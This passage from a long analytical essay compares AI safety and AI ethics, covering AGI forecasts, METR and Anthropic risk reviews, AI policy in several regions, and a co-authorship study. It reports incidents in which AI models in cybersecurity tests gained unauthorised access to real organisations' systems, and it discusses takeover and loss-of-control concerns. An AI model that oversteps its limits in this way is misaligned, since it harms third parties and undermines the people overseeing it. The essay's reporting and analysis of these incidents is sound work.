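
Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes METR's trials of such tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results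 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. On test design, METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led Epoch's own index of benchmark scores.

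The technology writer Ramez Naam has made the most detailed case that METR's time horizons mislead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's for the same models. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's central estimate for real work was only about 12 minutes.

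Some of that gap may come from the tasks rather than the models. Naam discusses the objection that employees sometimes ask for the impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model that did everything else perfectly would score 85%, and a few ordinary mistakes would take it below 80%. Naam also had hardly any data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead.

Even if the whole gap is real, how much it matters depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work double as fast as they do on METR's benchmark, real work is only 18 months behind. If they grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year. Naam argues, mainly from OpenAI's figures for June to October 2026, that they are growing more slowly. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but similar figures for another year or two could.

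### What forecasters expect, and how they have done

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). In spring 2026 it asked them about an AI system that is sold to the public, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as the human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published that June, reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert's forecast date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

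The experts also gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039, again assuming that it comes this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does suggests that a fairly cautious panel sees about a 20% chance of AGI within 13 years, though this is approximate because it combines medians from two questions. Anyone who thinks that learning to control such a system would take 15 years already has a reason to start. The definition of AGI is also demanding, so an AI could be dangerously good at breaking into computers but fail to meet it because it is mediocre at tax law.

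In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He later reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of the results.

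| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |
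| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

Todd himself gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Errors this large and consistent are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AGI is decades away. But the same forecasters were right about the economy, and the panel defines AGI in terms of doing people's jobs, so they could still be right about 2050 even though they underestimated progress in mathematics.

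The most prominent early forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research, which speeds up progress until superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, the superintelligence kills everyone. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

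Lifland, Halstead and colleagues pushed their AGI dates later during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026, according to *a visualization of changing agi timelines*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems that do research than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

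They changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. At twice the speed, a decade's progress at the old rate takes five years, or less if better AI speeds up the research further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year.

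Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecast that moves by a year or more because of one partly secret report is fragile. But that fragility doesn't support leaving AGI out, since the next report could move the date in either direction.

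### The break-ins during security tests

Some of the dangers have arrived before anything forecasters would agree to call AGI. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have reported similar incidents with Claude models, though those models had less to overcome.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was real. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, so Anthropic did not find the fourth case, from January, until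 August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The internet connection in the British tests was deliberate. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's limits in nine of the 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in such tests.

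Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender see these incidents as ordinary negligence. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026; roughly, "Is 'superintelligence' near? Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype"), they argue that the cause was poor security and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame from the company to its product. Their account fits the misconfigured tests well. An engineer who connects a hacking program to the internet by mistake has made a serious error, whatever the program then does. Treating the incidents as negligence also leads to useful remedies, such as better isolation, prompt disclosure and compensation for the organisations affected.

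It explains less about the British tests. The open connection made harm possible in all 43 runs, but the model went out of bounds in only nine, so the model's behaviour must be part of the explanation. Long-term researchers had worried about this behaviour for years. The 2015 research priorities included "containers" for an AI that might act like an attacker in the long-term list, and in the takeover argument an AI pursues its goal by means its makers never wanted. In these tests people had set the goal and the models went too far in pursuing it, but a takeover would require much more.

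These incidents affected real organisations, so a practitioner who works only on deployed systems could reasonably study them too. But the harm happened during testing, so a practitioner who waits until a product has customers would have missed them.

The European Commission has treated the incidents as a matter for present-day law. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they test and contain their models, and that some lawyers thought the EU's AI Act did not cover such tests because of its exemption for research. If those lawyers are right, the law has the same gap as Ng's distinction between a technology and an application.

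### Low risk, because the models aren't capable enough

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

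The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Two weeks later METR, which had much better access, reached a similar verdict in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

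For anyone deciding whether to set AGI aside, the reason the models were judged safe matters more than the verdict itself. If they were safe because Anthropic had learned to align them, that knowledge might carry over to their successors. But limited capability protects people only until the next sufficiently capable model, and the companies are spending their money to increase capability. Critics who think the alarm about 2026 models is exaggerated can cite METR in support, but they can't assume the same reasoning will hold for 2028 models.

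### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed case that there is still time. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, separates the invention of better AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and owners took decades to redesign buildings and jobs around the new source of power.

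Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They expect organisations to learn from such failures and give AI important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. They think this gives people many chances to notice a misaligned system before it has much power. In a follow-up guide that September, they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

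Figures from 2026 support them on adoption. Census Bureau figures reported by *Fortune* in December show that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, although the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. At METR's doubling time, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a lot of new capability has yet to affect most companies' profits.

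These figures give the share of businesses that use AI, so they count a bakery the same as a bank and don't show how much either uses it. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that some customers use it heavily. Still, if AGI means machines that do most office work, the figures are evidence that its effects on jobs and growth would take years to spread after it was invented.

They are much weaker evidence about loss of control, because the organisations closest to that danger adopt AI first. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before selling it, so the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic doesn't depend on how quickly other businesses adopt AI. The models that broke into other organisations' systems didn't need those organisations to adopt them first either. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research has its own bottlenecks, such as computing power and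 slow experiments, and that better defences would have stopped the break-ins. METR's results on judgement tasks, which Newsroom America says did not surprise Kapoor, give some support to the point about bottlenecks. The point about defences is reassuring only if defenders improve as quickly as the models do.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article in *Asterisk* with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be one if it arrived soon. Both sides accepted that it might not arrive this decade and that today's AI could keep failing at everyday tasks even as it saturated most benchmarks. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems.

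This narrows the dispute a good deal. The 37% in McKinsey's survey need not surprise either side, since neither expects ordinary companies to change first. They differ over whether automating AI research can take a company from today's models to strong AGI before the rest of society has time to adapt. The most useful evidence is therefore inside a handful of companies.

They also agreed that AI companies should be more open about this, and that governments should have enough expertise to notice if a company's AI began rapidly improving itself in secret. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can support these measures as readily as someone who expects it in 2027, because they would help to show which of them is right. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how far off such openness is. METR saw the evidence from Anthropic, but the public can read only the part that Anthropic allowed to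 be published.

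## Where have laws, standards and institutes drawn the line?

A government that passes a law or funds an institute has to put its scope in writing, unlike an engineer who privately decides to leave AGI alone. In 2016 and 2019, expert bodies in Washington and Brussels gave AGI only a minor place in their documents. From 2023 on, the best-known official work on AI safety dealt with the most capable models and more often left out discrimination. When officials left out a harm, they tended to argue that their own measures would help with it anyway or that somebody else was handling it, and rarely claimed that it was unreal. The first two claims are easier to check than forecasts about AGI.

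### Washington, 2016: the same policies either way

The Obama administration set out its view of AI in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), after five public workshops and 161 written responses. The council's Committee on Technology agreed with what it saw as the consensus among industry experts that AGI was at least decades away. The covering letter called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years. The committee may have been overconfident, since the same report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2040.

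The committee concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It thought superintelligence was far off, and that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the worries were justified. In its view, fixing today's security, privacy and safety problems would build the capacity to deal with worse ones, and the government could meanwhile pay for some research on longer-term capabilities.

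This argument from overlap doesn't depend on AGI being far away, and neither does the case that Janet Haven made to the Senate seven years later. Some of the written responses, collected in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), support it. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford wanted research on reward hacking and scalable oversight with very capable future systems in mind, while Google's X laboratory endorsed work on the same two problems to make better products.

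Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted that machine-learning researchers often build a system and see what happens, which is quick and usually harmless. He thought nobody should approach the final development of superintelligent machines that way, and wanted a theory for reasoning about such a machine before running it, even in tests.

MIRI, which exists because of worries about superintelligence, nevertheless called the report "very promising". It could do so because the policies on offer in 2016 were mostly research grants and better monitoring, which hardly anyone opposes. The overlap in policies ends when a government considers an expensive measure that makes sense only if the worries are justified, such as halting the training of large models. Because the committee expected "almost exactly the same policies" either way, it had no need to say what it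 would do in that case.

Barack Obama told *Wired* that if general intelligence was on the horizon, later generations would "see it coming and figure it out". Researchers at the workshops had suggested what to look for:

- a robot that can do the full range of housecleaning as well as a person
- a single method that handles applications which used to need several
- a solution to transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned in one task to many others

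Large language models have arguably passed the last two milestones, but the robot doesn't exist yet. The committee wanted agencies to watch for milestones but didn't say which policies should change when one was reached, so nobody had to act.

### Brussels, 2018 and 2019: from the main text to a footnote

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), to write ethics guidelines. Their *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) was published on 18 December. Its chapter on ethical purpose ended with five "critical concerns". Four were identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth was headed "Potential longer-term concerns", and the group warned that it had proved "highly controversial" among the members, who had not reached agreement.

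The longer-term examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form their own moral judgments and act on them) and AGI that keeps improving itself without supervision. The group accepted that such developments might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, so it favoured spending money to reduce the uncertainty. In one footnote, it explained that an AI carefully given human values might still build a successor that lacked them, because nothing guarantees that goals survive self-improvement. In another, it warned that conscious machines could suffer in large numbers.

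The final guidelines came out in April 2019. They kept the heading about longer-term concerns but changed most of what stood under it.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | The chapter on ethical purpose | A closing section of examples, after the practical checklist |
| AGI | In the main text, with a footnote on how self-improvement could undo alignment | Only in a footnote, which adds that many people consider such prospects unrealistic |
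| Reason for attention | Probability perhaps very low, possible harm very high | High impact, uncertain development |
| What to do | Keep the concerns in mind and invest in reducing the uncertainty | Keep the concerns in mind and assess them regularly |

The final text no longer includes a call for spending, and it doesn't specify who should carry out the regular assessments or when. It also omits the explanation of how self-improvement might go wrong, so readers new to the problem would not learn about it there.

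Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's philosophers, attacked the guidelines in an article for *Der Tagesspiegel*. In the excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and says they "ignore long-term risks". The last charge is slightly overstated, since a paragraph on those risks survived. Metzinger's larger loss was the "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI, which he and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting. By his account, the two proposed to rule out lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control.

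Metzinger recalled that the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, gently asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. He wrote in slides for a March 2019 talk at the European Parliament, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more." The group did accept that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, and that a system should then not go ahead in that form.

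Citizen scoring, a present concern in 2019, and uncontrollable AI, largely a future one, lost their status as red lines at the same time. On Metzinger's account, then, the group weakened both kinds of prohibition rather than putting present harms ahead of distant ones.

Metzinger blames the companies. In his slides, he counts 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the dispute over AGI differently. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she recalls that members argued about AGI and artificial moral agents "until the last hour of the last meeting". Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment but disagreed about whether these two were among those risks, and their disagreements often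 did not follow the interests they represented. The more than 500 people who commented on the draft were also split over AGI.

Smuha had reason to defend a process she had coordinated, but her account and Metzinger's are compatible if they describe different deletions. A company has an obvious motive to resist a red line that might one day forbid a product, but much less to gain from moving artificial consciousness into a footnote. The group's rules may explain that change better. They required consensus if at all possible, which gave members who thought AGI was fantasy considerable power over any strong sentence about it, whether or not they worked for a company. A footnote recording the disagreement is a natural result of that rule. Any member could have published a dissenting opinion, but none did, including Metzinger.

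Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final guidelines. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and his view that industry uses ethical debate to delay regulation. Both still considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. Häggström quotes Metzinger's list of what the group had destroyed, which includes concrete applications and case studies as well as long-term risks.

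### What the Cambridge researchers asked for

Avin and Belfield, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, work on threats of human extinction, but their response to the draft did not mention AGI. They wanted robustness and safety to be requirements for trustworthy AI in their own right, since nobody would call a bridge trustworthy if it might fall down or couldn't withstand an attack. The final text combined the two into one requirement, separate from the rest.

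Most of their submission listed methods borrowed from computer security and other fields. These included "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, confidential reporting of flaws, protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring of the chips, data and skilled people that AI development needs. They took the methods mainly from a report on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI within five years. They considered the "robot apocalypse" a poor way to talk about the subject.

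Some of these ideas had more success than the paragraph on AGI and now appear in the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to attack their own models in tests, known as red-teaming, and it identifies those models partly by how much computing power was used to train them. There is no evidence that the Cambridge submission caused this. But 52 experts had failed to decide in nine months whether AGI is realistic, and legislators can require red-teaming without settling that question.

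The group's less controversial work also lasted. Organisations tested its checklist in the second half of 2019, and according to the European Commission, the experts published a final version in July 2020 so that developers and users of AI could assess their own systems.

### Bletchley and the company frameworks

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, after warnings that AI could cause human extinction had made headlines that spring. The organisers limited the summit to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They focused mainly on misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and on loss of control.

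In an introduction published before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government said that the summit's focus on frontier AI was not meant to play down bias, misinformation or job losses. It thought that existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best ways to deal with those problems. This was reasonable for international processes, because the EU was negotiating its AI Act and the Council of Europe was drafting a treaty on AI and human rights, which it opened for signature in September 2024. The claim was weaker for the UK's own policies, because the government had decided earlier in 2023 to rely on existing regulators and not to pass a new law on AI.

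More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, objected in an open letter two days before the summit. They wrote that it had marginalised the people most affected by AI, such as workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers profiled by postcode. The government could answer their complaint about the summit's subject by pointing to other forums. But they also objected to the guest list, on which technology companies were far better represented than workers. Pointing to other forums doesn't answer that objection, since a trade union may have something to say about frontier models as well.

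Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, widened the subject in a London speech during the summit by asking whether it wasn't "existential" for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. This stretches the word well beyond human extinction, but she made the political point that governments also have obligations to people like him.

The Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU, mentions fairness, bias and privacy before turning to catastrophic harm. The commitments that followed were narrower. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating when the severe risks from a model would become intolerable. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and tests each new model for it. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add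 safeguards or hold the model back.

Most of these frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, according to *Whose Safety?*, which draws on an international survey of them. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a model that systematically disadvantaged Black applicants for jobs or housing would not trigger them. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory results.

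Companies could fairly point out that discrimination doesn't suit a capability threshold. Only a fairly advanced model can help much with a pathogen, but even a very simple program can discriminate, as the hospital software did. A trigger can also depend on a measured harm, however. A company could decide, for example, not to sell a model for screening job applicants if its error rates for two groups differ by more than a stated amount. NVIDIA's compulsory review shows that a company can attach a consequence to discrimination in the same document as its other risks. Companies already test for bias and publish some of the results, but without a trigger they are free to release a model whatever its score is.

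### The AI Act's two tracks

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, covers both kinds of danger but under separate rules. It regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because of what they can do, and "high-risk" systems because of what people use them for.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A large language model that its maker offers for many purposes | Software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams; AI in a medical device |
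| Harms in view | For the most capable models, large-scale danger to health, safety, public security, rights or society | Unfair or mistaken decisions about individuals; injury from faulty products |
| Main duties | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most capable, also testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity | Risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy |
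| When they apply | Duties since August 2025; the Commission's powers since August 2026 | December 2027 for most listed uses; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The law classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers are behind its questions to Anthropic and OpenAI about their escaped agents.

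An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed the Act's high-risk duties. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that they will apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. When the Commission proposed the delay, it mainly cited late technical standards. The Act requires, for example, suitable training data and sufficient accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn these requirements into specifications that an engineer can follow. Without them, a company selling hiring software would have to guess how to comply. That is a real difficulty, but the delay also means that applicants rejected by such software must wait longer for the Act's protections.

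Such applicants still have some protection during the delay, because European laws against discrimination and on personal data already apply to employers who use AI. The Act's outright bans have also applied since February 2025, and they include social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines. The Act does not cover military systems, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons, and it does not ban AI that people cannot control.

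It deals with loss of control through a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help makers of general-purpose models follow the law. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies. The chapter on safety puts four risks in the top rank, and signatories with the most capable models must always assess them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
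- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

A company also has to consider other dangers, including those to fundamental rights, but it has to assess one fully only if it concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the compulsory risks, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to the optional ones. Civil-society groups protested the change.

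One can defend this ranking as the British government defended Bletchley. Discrimination mostly happens when somebody uses a model to make decisions about people, so the rules for high-risk uses are the natural place to catch it. But those rules start to apply 16 months after the Commission got its powers over the models, so until December 2027 the Code leaves discrimination largely to duties that are not yet binding.

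Some harms may also be covered by neither track. Metzinger was among the ethicists who warned of this in 2020, when the Commission first proposed to check only high-risk AI before sale. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* records that they welcomed the checks but feared that the distinction between high and low risk was so crude that it might become a "Trojan horse" for everything not clearly labelled as high-risk. A possible example is the flattering version of ChatGPT from April 2025. Chatting with a lonely teenager is not on the list of high-risk uses, and it is unclear whether unintended flattery counts as large-scale manipulation.

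### The renamed institutes

Britain created its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute's first plans were broader than the summit's agenda and included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

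The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change. If that is right, it was doing little about bias before. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was still alarmed that the government had explicitly excluded bias. British regulators can enforce equality law when an employer uses a biased system, but few have staff who can test a frontier model before its release, as the government's institute does.

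The British institute kept long-term risk within its remit, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on aligning advanced AI. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's job, by contrast, was to help industry and to test models for "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

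*WIRED* had already reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the American institute's outside researchers no longer mentioned AI fairness, responsible AI or AI safety, and asked them instead to reduce "ideological bias". In its AI plan that July, the administration told NIST, the centre's parent body, to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. NIST's own list of what makes AI trustworthy includes fairness.

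Britain's renaming can reasonably be read as a victory for AI safety over AI ethics. America's is harder to read that way, because it also dropped the word "safety", and its standard of "demonstrable" risk is hard to apply to loss of control. A laboratory can demonstrate that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, but it can show only possible warning signs of a takeover, such as a model that breaks out of a test. Whether the American centre studies those signs depends on how its directors interpret "demonstrable". Both countries gave the most priority to weapons and cyberattacks, which a government can treat as matters of national security without taking a side on either superintelligence or racial justice.

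### African strategies

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so their governments can't test such a model before release or easily order its maker to change it. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) looked at how African governments, which are in this position, draw the line between near-term and long-term AI risk. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union.

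They distinguish "proximate" risks, which come from existing systems, from "structural" ones, which may grow as AI becomes more capable. Disinformation, bias, surveillance and cybercrime are proximate. The structural risks include advanced AI that pursues the wrong goals, the concentration of power in a few companies or states, and the weakening of democratic control. Where African governments discuss risk, they deal overwhelmingly with the proximate kind, and they have reasons to. During Kenya's 2022 election, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions.

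All 13 national strategies put a high emphasis on economic development. On safety they differ a great deal:

| Attention to safety in the national strategy | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgments, and a strategy can differ from what a government says in public. Ethiopia's strategy scores medium to high, but the government's public statements score low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Kenya's strategy also goes somewhat beyond immediate concerns by discussing the power of large platforms and foreign control of Kenyan data.

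One explanation is that safety is a luxury that governments will pay for after clinics and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan think this is incomplete, because disinformation and job losses are already happening and dependence on foreign technology is already growing. This is a good argument against postponing all work on AI risk, but a weaker one for spending on misaligned superintelligence, because a health ministry with too few nurses can reasonably doubt that its own spending would make any difference there.

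Iluobe and Selvan accept that no country can deal with structural risks through its own laws alone. They want African governments to take a larger part in writing international rules, which costs much less than running a national testing institute. A country that uses foreign models in its hospitals and elections has an interest in how developers test them, and other governments are now negotiating those tests on its behalf.

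## How separate are the two research communities, and can they be joined?

Published papers show whom researchers work with and what they study. Two large counts of these papers, from December 2025 and November 2026, found a gap between AI safety and AI ethics, though it differs from the one people usually describe. About half of the researchers with more than one paper had used the vocabulary of both fields, and hardly any published safety papers dealt with the catastrophes the field is known for.

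### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classed papers with only safety terms as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They classed each author by the same rule, using all of that person's papers.

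Two authors are linked if they wrote at least one of these papers together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links joined two people from the same group, a measure called homophily. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author. The figure for ethics authors was 68.2%.

A high share of links within groups doesn't prove much by itself. If 95% of authors belonged to one group, about 90% of links would stay inside a group even if everyone chose partners at random. Roytburg and Miller therefore built two random baselines. In one, they kept every link and randomly reassigned the group labels. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but drew new partners. They ran each baseline 1,000 times and found that homophily was clearly higher in the real network.

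They don't give the average homophily of the random networks, but it is easy to estimate. Every link has two ends, one for each author. If safety authors hold a share *s* of the ends and ethics authors hold the rest, then random pairing gives

*chance homophily = s² + (1 − s)²*

The published percentages imply that *s* is about 0.55, so about half of the links would stay within a group by chance. The actual figure is 83%, so chance alone doesn't explain the separation.

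It is less clear which authors the figure describes. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% were purely safety, 22% purely ethics and 51% mixed. If half of the authors work in both fields, it seems odd that more than four in five links stay within one field. This is probably because the calculation had no mixed group. With only two groups, rates of 73.5% and 68.2% produce an overall rate of exactly 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out the mixed authors or to have assigned each to the nearer field. If they left them out, the finding is that specialists in one field rarely write with specialists in the other, which is less surprising.

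The criteria for the mixed label are also loose. A safety researcher with ten papers is labelled mixed if one abstract contains one ethics term, and the two lists of terms overlap, since "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list. So the 51% probably overstates how many people work seriously on both subjects.

According to the study's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results give this figure for authors instead. The best-connected 5% of authors, a couple of hundred people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. This concentration reveals very little about safety and ethics in particular, because the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. A few prolific authors connect everyone else in this network, whatever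 their subject.

The co-authorship chains suggest a modest gap between the two communities. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs in which both people work on ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. People can also read and use each other's work without writing together, which Roytburg and Miller acknowledge they didn't measure.

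### Most safety papers study present models

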